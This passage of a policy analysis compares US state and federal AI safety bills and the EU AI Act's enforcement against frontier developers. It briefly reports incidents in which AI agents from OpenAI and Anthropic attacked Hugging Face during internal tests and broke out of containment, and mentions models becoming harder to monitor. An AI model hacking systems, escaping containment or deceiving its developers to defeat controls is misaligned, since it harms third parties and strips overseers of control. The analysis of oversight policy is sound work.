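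Under the law's narrow definition of an incident, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 caused no reported injuries, so it would probably have qualified only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The state might therefore never have recorded the event that moved the most safety resources at OpenAI.

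Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. This is a small sum for the companies concerned. Anthropic's prospectus put its spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, which had 181 days:

$8.95 billion ÷ (181 × 24 hours) ≈ $2.1 million an hour

The maximum penalty for one violation would therefore pay for about half an hour of Anthropic's computing. A fine of that size would not by itself make an expensive safeguard worth buying, though several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could hurt a company with customers and investors.

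### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster, another law firm, concludes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

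The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The negotiations removed this prohibition, which was the provision most relevant to capability assessments. Under it, a government test that found such a risk would have been strong evidence against a developer that released the model anyway. Legislators also agreed to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

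New York still goes further than California in supervision. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the additions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can issue rules, and the law requires developers to fund it through fees. These fees pay for supervision but do not make any model safer by themselves.

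Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also sets requirements for publishing the audit results, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026).

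The auditor checks whether a developer complied with its own framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. A company could pass every year with a framework that commits it to very little, and SaferAI's median score of 18 per cent for developers' frameworks suggests that many of them commit to little. But the audit could help show whether a company devoted the resources its plan required, which outsiders can rarely tell. If a framework commits a company to monitor its AI agents around the clock, an auditor can ask for the staff rota and the computing records.

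### Where a state's yearly report could lead

From January 2027, three Californian bodies must produce yearly reports under SB 53:

- The Office of Emergency Services reports on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.
- The attorney general reports on disclosures by employees who assess or manage safety risks.
- The Department of Technology reviews recent evidence and recommends whether to change the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers.

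The Department of Technology's review is the closest thing in the statute to a periodic assessment of the field, but it concerns the law's coverage, not the safeguards companies should have. The incident and employee reports are anonymous and aggregated. Because the law covers only a few companies and defines incidents narrowly, these reports may contain little that a developer's engineers could use.

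All three reports go to the Legislature, and two also go to the governor. SB 53 does not require developers to consider or respond to them. A developer has to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it could take a report into account then. Otherwise the report would have to lead to a new law, or to a standard that developers would have to discuss in their frameworks.

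That could take nearly two years. An incident in February 2027 might first appear in the January 2028 report. If legislators passed an amendment that summer, it would normally take effect in January 2029. If the length of software task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would double almost six times between the incident and the amendment taking effect.

New York could act sooner because its new office, which will publish an annual report on AI safety from 2028, can also make rules. The same officials could turn a finding into a requirement without waiting for the legislature. They would have to stay within the powers the RAISE Act gives them, which do not include banning unreasonably risky releases, a provision deleted from the bill. Until the office writes such a rule, nothing appears to require developers to respond to its report either.

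### The American AI Security Act: carry out what the review recommends

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes a process with four main steps:

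1. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
2. The NSA has 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill allows one extension of 30 days.
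3. The developer generally has to implement the NSA's recommendations before it deploys the model.
4. If the government does not finish the review in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a similar role, but developers take part voluntarily and need not fix what it finds. The bill would require developers to undergo the review and, in most cases, to fix the problems found. The company would receive a list of actions to take, and would have to find the staff and computing power to carry them out or keep the model off the market.

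The bill does not set how much developers must spend. Following a recommendation to retrain a filter might cost little, while following one to protect a model from theft by a foreign intelligence service could take many months and a great deal of money. A token change could satisfy a vague recommendation to "strengthen monitoring," but not a recommendation that named the attacks the monitoring had to stop.

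Every covered developer would face the same wait of up to 60 days, so the review itself would give none of them much advantage over the others. But a company that had built good safeguards before the review might have nothing to fix, while a careless rival would lose weeks of sales making repairs. This is the strongest economic argument for the bill, since it would turn early safety work from a competitive burden into a way to reach customers sooner. For the incentive to work, the NSA would have to be more open about its criteria than it is about the current voluntary benchmark.

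The rule on late reviews protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also makes the duty depend on the NSA's capacity to meet its deadlines. AISI's experience suggests that two months would allow automated tests, manual attacks and some specialist work, but developers now release models often, and each substantial modification would start another review. An understaffed agency could miss deadlines, or meet them by making only the recommendations that were easiest to write. Developers might also supply information slowly if the review period began before they had handed everything over, so the Commerce Department's rules would need to define carefully when it begins.

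Gottheimer rejects leaving the job to private testers, who in his view lack the capacity and security clearances. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he presents the bill as a way to deploy AI safely and still win the race. The review as described has two large gaps. It covers cyber and weapons risks but not a model's tendency to exceed its instructions, and it takes place before release, which may be too late to prevent incidents during internal evaluations, such as the Hugging Face attack.

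### The FRONTIER Act: federal minimum requirements and licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) takes a different approach. It would mainly regulate plans, but a new Commerce Department official would decide what every plan must contain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

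The bill uses past spending as well as revenue to decide which developers to cover. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Unlike SB 53, this test would cover a well-funded laboratory with relatively little revenue. Development spending includes money for security and evaluation, so the definition would count some safety costs. But it doesn't separate them from other development costs, and no provision requires developers to spend a minimum share on safety.

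The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The official would then review them at least once a year and update them as necessary. A national assessment could feed into company plans here more directly than under any of the state laws:

- An official assessment finds a common weakness.
- The Under Secretary adds a requirement to fix it at the next yearly review.
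- Every large developer has to change its framework.
- Independent auditors check each year whether the developer follows the framework.

The bill does not require the Under Secretary to use findings from CAISI or any other assessor, so their use would depend on the official's judgement. Any federal rule based on them would also need the usual public consultation, which takes months.

An "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary, would provide an additional check on very large developers. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its plan, whereas this assessor would also judge whether the plan and safeguards were good enough. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

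An invented example shows how a government finding could affect that verdict. Suppose an assessor values a model's benefits at $20 billion and sees a 1 per cent chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. A new official test then persuades the assessor that the chance is 3 per cent:

- before the test: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, less than the benefits
- after the test: 0.03 × $1 trillion = $30 billion, more than the benefits

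The developer would need better safeguards to pass, even though the official test did not require any. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities with much confidence, and the bill prescribes no formula. A developer could also argue for a higher estimate of the benefits instead of reducing the risk.

Later regulations would largely determine whether the developer must follow an assessor's advice. Each assessor would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action, and the Under Secretary would have to specify when such action becomes mandatory. The licensing rules would encourage assessors to be strict. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

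The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that, under the bill, an assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, which would give the developer a specific reason to pay for the missing safeguard. The bill would bar federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds by any other means, so it might also prevent some improvised interventions like those of June 2026.

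Breaking the rules on transparency or verification would carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Defying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day.

Critics doubt that the federal government could enforce such a system. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warns that the wider draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would fall short without a federal workforce to support it. Brendan Steinhauser of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action responds to doubts about private assessors by arguing that doing without them would be riskier.

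Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill, and on 19 November she released a section-by-section outline of the new version, which mainly changes the bill's effect on state law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, where AI takes over much of the work of building its successors. These additions concern plans and reports. Trahan had not published the new text by late November, so it was too early to say whether assessors' recommendations would bind developers more tightly.

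### A shutdown power and a federal evaluation programme

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) addresses accidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if their operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to slow or stop these systems, and would have to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

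The requirement to build a reliable shutdown system would make some companies spend money on safety regardless of what a government test found. OpenAI built something similar after its own incidents, so it might not need to spend much more. The bill's effect on release would depend on an accident rather than a prior assessment. The bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to third parties. It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face attack that inspired it, which began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

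Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed a federal evaluation programme in 2025. Blumenthal explains in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that a federal body would examine advanced models for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties and inform the public. The senators said the main benefit would be better information for Congress and the public. The programme would cover more kinds of harm than Gottheimer's review, but a developer could help achieve all these aims without changing its safety plan or budget.

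| Bill | Plans | Release | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Developers share test results and deployment plans with the NSA | Generally has to wait until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | No set amount; the cost depends on the recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Must meet federal minimum requirements, with a yearly review of those requirements | The secretary of commerce can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Past AI spending decides coverage; no minimum for safety |
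| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to slow or stop their systems | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | No set amount; companies pay for the shutdown capability |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No planning duty among the sponsors' stated aims | A federal body tests advanced models | No spending duty among the sponsors' stated aims |

### Whose rule should be common

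Nearly everyone in this debate wants the leading developers to face the same rule, but they disagree about whether Congress should set the only rule or a minimum that states may exceed. The first approach, which lawyers call preemption with a ceiling, would displace stricter state law. They call the second a federal floor.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would come close to setting a ceiling on state AI regulation, barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and apply general laws, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte,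 the sponsors argue that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

Levi and colleagues call the existing state laws a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them so similar that they form "a de facto national compliance standard". Both descriptions are partly right. The framework duties are nearly the same in all three states, but the reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and only Illinois requires an audit. A developer with customers in every state can mostly comply by following the strictest version of each duty, though it will still need lawyers to track the differences. If more states add incompatible requirements, some of the money for safety teams could go to paperwork.

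State law can create a common mandate for companies that serve the whole American market, so competition between developers does not require a ceiling. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell in Illinois, they all need the Illinois audit, and none gains an advantage by skipping it. State law is weaker against a foreign developer with no American business to lose, but federal law would face some of the same difficulty.

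A federal ceiling would matter more for how quickly the rules could respond to new findings. If a national assessment revealed a danger that federal rules did not cover, states could not require developers to address it in the areas reserved to Congress. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would turn the current floor for state AI law into a federal ceiling. Supporters can answer that the Under Secretary's yearly review would keep the federal rules up to date, if the administration in office wanted to tighten them.

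The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition to the June draft within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Earlier attempts to restrict state AI regulation had failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to use the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

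Trahan's November outline switches to a federal floor, which would displace only weaker state rules. Lieu is drafting his own testing and auditing bill on the same principle. In December 2025 he accepted that federal rules could replace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", but he would reject a bill that treated the federal standard as a ceiling. Even California presented its law partly as a substitute for federal action. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom's signing statement, which stressed the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

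In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the department has to persuade a court that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so an act of Congress would largely decide whether California could enforce it.

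### Prospects in the next Congress

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then expires, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again in the 120th Congress. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act to pass in the remaining weeks.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. Lau and colleagues give them majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu will join the House leadership, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will enter the House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reports that Wiener wants federal safety requirements with independent verification and fines. The firm expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

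A majority in the House is enough to pass a bill there. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress could override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, the sponsors would need this many Republicans:

- House: 290 − 259 = 31
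- Senate: 67 − 56 = 11

These numbers make the sponsors' choice between a floor and a ceiling harder. A floor would attract more Democrats and safety groups, but Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and she may proceed without him. A ceiling would probably appeal more to Trump, who has attacked state AI laws and might not sign a bill without one. But it would lose Democratic votes, and Democrats control the agenda in Congress.

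Trump's response to a mandatory review is also hard to predict. His June order ruled out mandatory licensing under its testing provisions, yet his administration delayed models from two companies the same month. Sponsors could try to avoid a separate veto fight by attaching a narrow testing duty to a defence bill that the president wants to sign. Members of both parties are now trying to do this with limits on chip exports.

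If Congress remains deadlocked, the states will continue to set the binding rules. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments in November. Unless those states go beyond the California model, they will add more duties to publish plans and report incidents, but developers will still not have to change their spending in response to official findings.

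## The EU AI Act: a binding duty with a regulator that can test models

The European Union already has a single market-wide law on the risks of advanced AI models, while Congress is still debating one. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Unlike AISI and CAISI, the Commission's AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent and require safeguards.

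### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on them. The market effect can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

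According to the law firm Steptoe, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists. Providers, the Act's term for companies that put models on the market, must notify the Commission when they develop such a model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this duty also applies to open-source models.

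The European computing threshold is a tenth of California's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside SB 53 but under the strictest European duties, unless its provider persuaded the Commission that it posed no systemic risk. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the threshold might soon cover too many models. If it did, the AI Office would have to divide its testers among more companies, including some well behind the frontier.

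*Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure

The article does not say how much risk may remain after mitigation or how much a provider must spend on it.

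### The Code of Practice step by step

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these four duties into ten commitments. Companies choose whether to sign the Code. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, as several of these companies already did voluntarily. The framework must set out risk tiers and the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. That forecast could lead a company to fund safeguards before it needs them. The framework must also explain whether governments' views influence decisions to develop, release or use a model, and by what process, though a company could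 comply by writing that they have no influence.

Next, the signatory identifies each model's risks, including some that every signatory must consider. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that the Commission expects providers to address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

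For other risks, the signatory must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel, and outside initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code gives the international network of AI safety institutes as an example of such an initiative. If the AI Office endorsed the network, signatories would have to consider relevant findings that AISI shared through it in their risk assessments, even though Britain is not an EU member and has no such rule itself.

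The signatory then tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". A word would be hard for an outsider to compare with a government's figure.

The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For every compulsory risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

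This rule resembles the if-then test that SaferAI used to grade frameworks, and it has no exception for a company whose rivals release riskier models. A competitor's release can still lower a company's required security spending, because the Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. Protecting the weaker model from theft would achieve little in that case.

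Finally, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the signatory justifies the decision to proceed and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The signatory also explains whether input from outsiders informed the decision, so the AI Office can check whether an official finding reached the people who decided to proceed.

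| Occasion | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| New or revised framework | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy | Within five business days of approval |
| Framework in use | Assess whether it is adequate and whether the company follows it | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |
| Release of a model | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report |
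| One of the company's most capable models is on the market | Update the Model Report | At least every six months |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving a model | Send an initial incident report | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement |

A company can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. But it must update the report sooner if new evidence undermines its case for the model's safety. An official finding could therefore force a reassessment before the next scheduled update.

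### The measure on staff, money and computing power

Measure 8.2 of the Code comes closer to regulating safety investment than anything in the British or American arrangements. It requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. Those resources must include staff, money, computing power and access to information. The rule against proceeding while a risk is unacceptable covers release time, the remaining part of safety investment.

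The measure requires resources to be "appropriate for the systemic risks", and the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating those risks. The measure sets no minimum budget, share of computing power or ratio of safety staff to other researchers.

Even so, the wording ties resources to risk, so a developer should have to provide more resources if its model is found to be more dangerous than it had thought. Suppose six people work on a company's biological safeguards, and an official test shows that a novice can defeat the safeguards in ten minutes. The AI Office could ask why six people are still enough. The company might reply that the team needs better software, not more people, and nothing in the Code would settle the disagreement.

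Signatories must disclose some of this information. The framework must state who is responsible for each part of risk management, but need not include their budgets. The Model Report must describe the access and other resources that the company gives its internal evaluation teams. By comparing reports, the AI Office could see whether those resources grew after a worrying finding, which is more than outsiders can usually learn. The company can leave this information out of the published summary of a Model Report.

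The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this part of the Code. It focuses on who at a company should be responsible for risk, because the Commission sees the greatest need for clarification there. It covers resources in less depth, offering priorities for carrying out the measure on resources but no detailed checklist like the one for allocating responsibilities.

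### From an alert to a changed plan

Official findings can also reach a developer through the Commission's powers under Articles 90 to 93 of the Act, which apply whether or not the company signed the Code.

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the panel, most of whom work in academia. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the World Internet Conference's assessment of national AI governance.

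Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel. The Commission can ask for access to the model's source code and appoint outside experts to do the testing.

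Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or mitigate a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these measures "requests", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores them. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million:

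€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California. Building an expensive safeguard could cost less than a fine that large.

In an invented case, an alert might change a company's plan as follows:

1. On 1 March the panel alerts the AI Office to a new jailbreak that defeats a model's biological safeguards within minutes.
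2. In mid-March the Commission informs the board of member states' representatives and asks the developer for its test results and the resources behind its safeguards.
3. In April the developer replies that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission appoints two experts to test the model.
4. In June the tests confirm the weakness, and the Commission opens talks with the developer before it issues an order.
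5. On 31 July the developer offers to monitor all conversations about dangerous pathogens and to expand the responsible team from 6 people to 15. The Commission makes the offer legally binding.

In this case, the developer's plan addresses the finding and specifies the resources, which the developer cannot quietly drop when a rival releases a new model. Article 93 of the Act makes this possible by letting the Commission make a provider's commitments binding. But the Commission decides whether to act on an alert from the panel, and it can require mitigation only if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated" concern. The panel also needs enough access to notice the problem.

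Speed is another weakness, because models could become much more capable during the five months in this example. A signatory should react earlier, because under the Code it is supposed to consider information from the panel and reassess a model when its safety case weakens. A company that disputes the finding could still wait for the Commission to prove it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's first major safety cases came from the July accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' attacks before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. When enforcement began, the Commission introduced tools for complaints and whistleblowers. It also named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement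 of AI Act transparency rules*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, so it has little to do with safety investment.

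For general-purpose models, a request for information under Article 91 is legally binding, and an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional, as a simple request to the provider of an AI system, such as a chatbot, would be.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" that the providers got their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) reports in the German article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised this power before in connection with particular incidents.

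Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, then confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and afterwards contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes what the companies had to answer:

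- every instance in which a model had broken out of its containment
- whether the incidents had affected the EU
- what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices as a result

With the last question, the Commission came close to asking whether the accidents had changed safety investment. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine. The Commission has not published the replies. In November it was also asking about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which cites the news site Rapporteur.

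Formal proceedings may follow. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These proceedings could test a limit of the Act, which exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that their incidents happened during internal tests and are therefore exempt. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during research. Article 55 supports that reading because it mentions risks from development, and signatories of the Code promise to assess risks both before and after release. If the companies won, the kind of accident that led OpenAI to shift the most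 resources would largely escape European enforcement.

There is no public evidence so far that an EU finding has changed a developer's safety spending. OpenAI restricted its models and paused some training before the first formal requests. The approaching enforcement date may have added some pressure, especially since both companies were already talking to the Commission.

### Who signed and who did not

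*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X, the group that develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

X's partial signature makes no difference to safety investment, because the chapter it accepted contains the measure on resources. Meta has not accepted that chapter, but Article 55 still binds the company if it provides models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires companies that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate.

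Meta therefore has more freedom in how it manages risk but is less certain that the Commission will accept the result. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission could use the Code as a reference when it assesses Meta, but it could not fine the company merely for departing from the Code, because Meta did not sign it.

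The Act imposes the same duties on all companies that want to sell advanced models in the EU, wherever they are based. By contrast, the White House accord covers only the six companies that signed it. A developer can avoid the European duties by keeping a model out of the EU, but it then gives up customers in 27 countries.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Signatories under the same mandate can still reach different levels of safety, because each defines its own risk tiers and decides whether its model stays within them. A cautious company could stop at a 1 per cent chance of a disaster while a rival accepted 3 per cent, and both could claim to follow the Code. The cautious company would spend more on safeguards and release its model later.

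Defenders of the Code can point out that companies must justify their criteria to a regulator that can test models and impose fines. The Code also calls for methods that are at least state of the art, so a company cannot freely choose an outdated test that its model will pass. CSET argues that the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices".

In December 2025, five months after the Code appeared, SaferAI gave every company a low score for how its documents defined tolerable risk. The Commission could not yet impose fines, and signatories may have given the AI Office more detail than they published. Still, the scores suggest that signing the Code was not enough to produce clear limits. The AI Office could get clearer limits by rejecting weak justifications, especially if it published its reasons so that other companies could follow them.

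To do that well, the Office needs people who can check technical claims. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and other signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build enough capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the Commission could have strong legal powers but depend on the companies it regulates for most of its evidence.

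The Commission says it is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report that draws on Heise. It can also hire outside experts rather than employ every specialist it needs. This is only partly reassuring, because the test environments were still under construction in September and the scientific panel was still deciding the scope of its first work in November. AISI's work on its hardest cyber range suggests that building such environments can take months.

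Chloé Touzet of SaferAI suggested to Soares that regulators focus on the few providers with the most capable models and act before a major incident. That would make better use of a small team, and those providers probably account for most of the risk.

### A supranational assessor

AISI and CAISI work for national governments, while the AI Office works for the EU, and the Commission's decisions on a model apply in every member state. A company therefore cannot escape a finding by moving its European headquarters to another member state, and governments cannot compete for its investment by offering weaker supervision. Developers also need only one set of evaluations for the whole market, which leaves more money for safety work than 27 separate sets would.

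Member states keep responsibility for national security, so the AI Office has no spy agency comparable to the NSA and may know less than a national government about which groups are trying to misuse a model. The Code also lets companies redact their Model Reports if their own country's national security laws require it. An American developer might therefore have to withhold the result of the NSA's classified hacking test from the AI Office, even if that result was the best evidence of the model's danger.

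Most frontier developers are American, so European enforcement can also become a trade dispute. After the Commission moved to fine Google €890 million under a separate law in July, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. A developer that expects the US government to defend it may be slower to spend money to meet a European demand. Virkkunen is seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, but the EU has so far failed to persuade Trump.

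## Bank stress tests: an official assessment that sets how much firms must hold

The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, but no formula sets how much the developer must spend. American bank supervisors do use a formula to set capital requirements. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much every large bank would lose in a severe recession, and the estimate normally determines part of the capital the bank must have.

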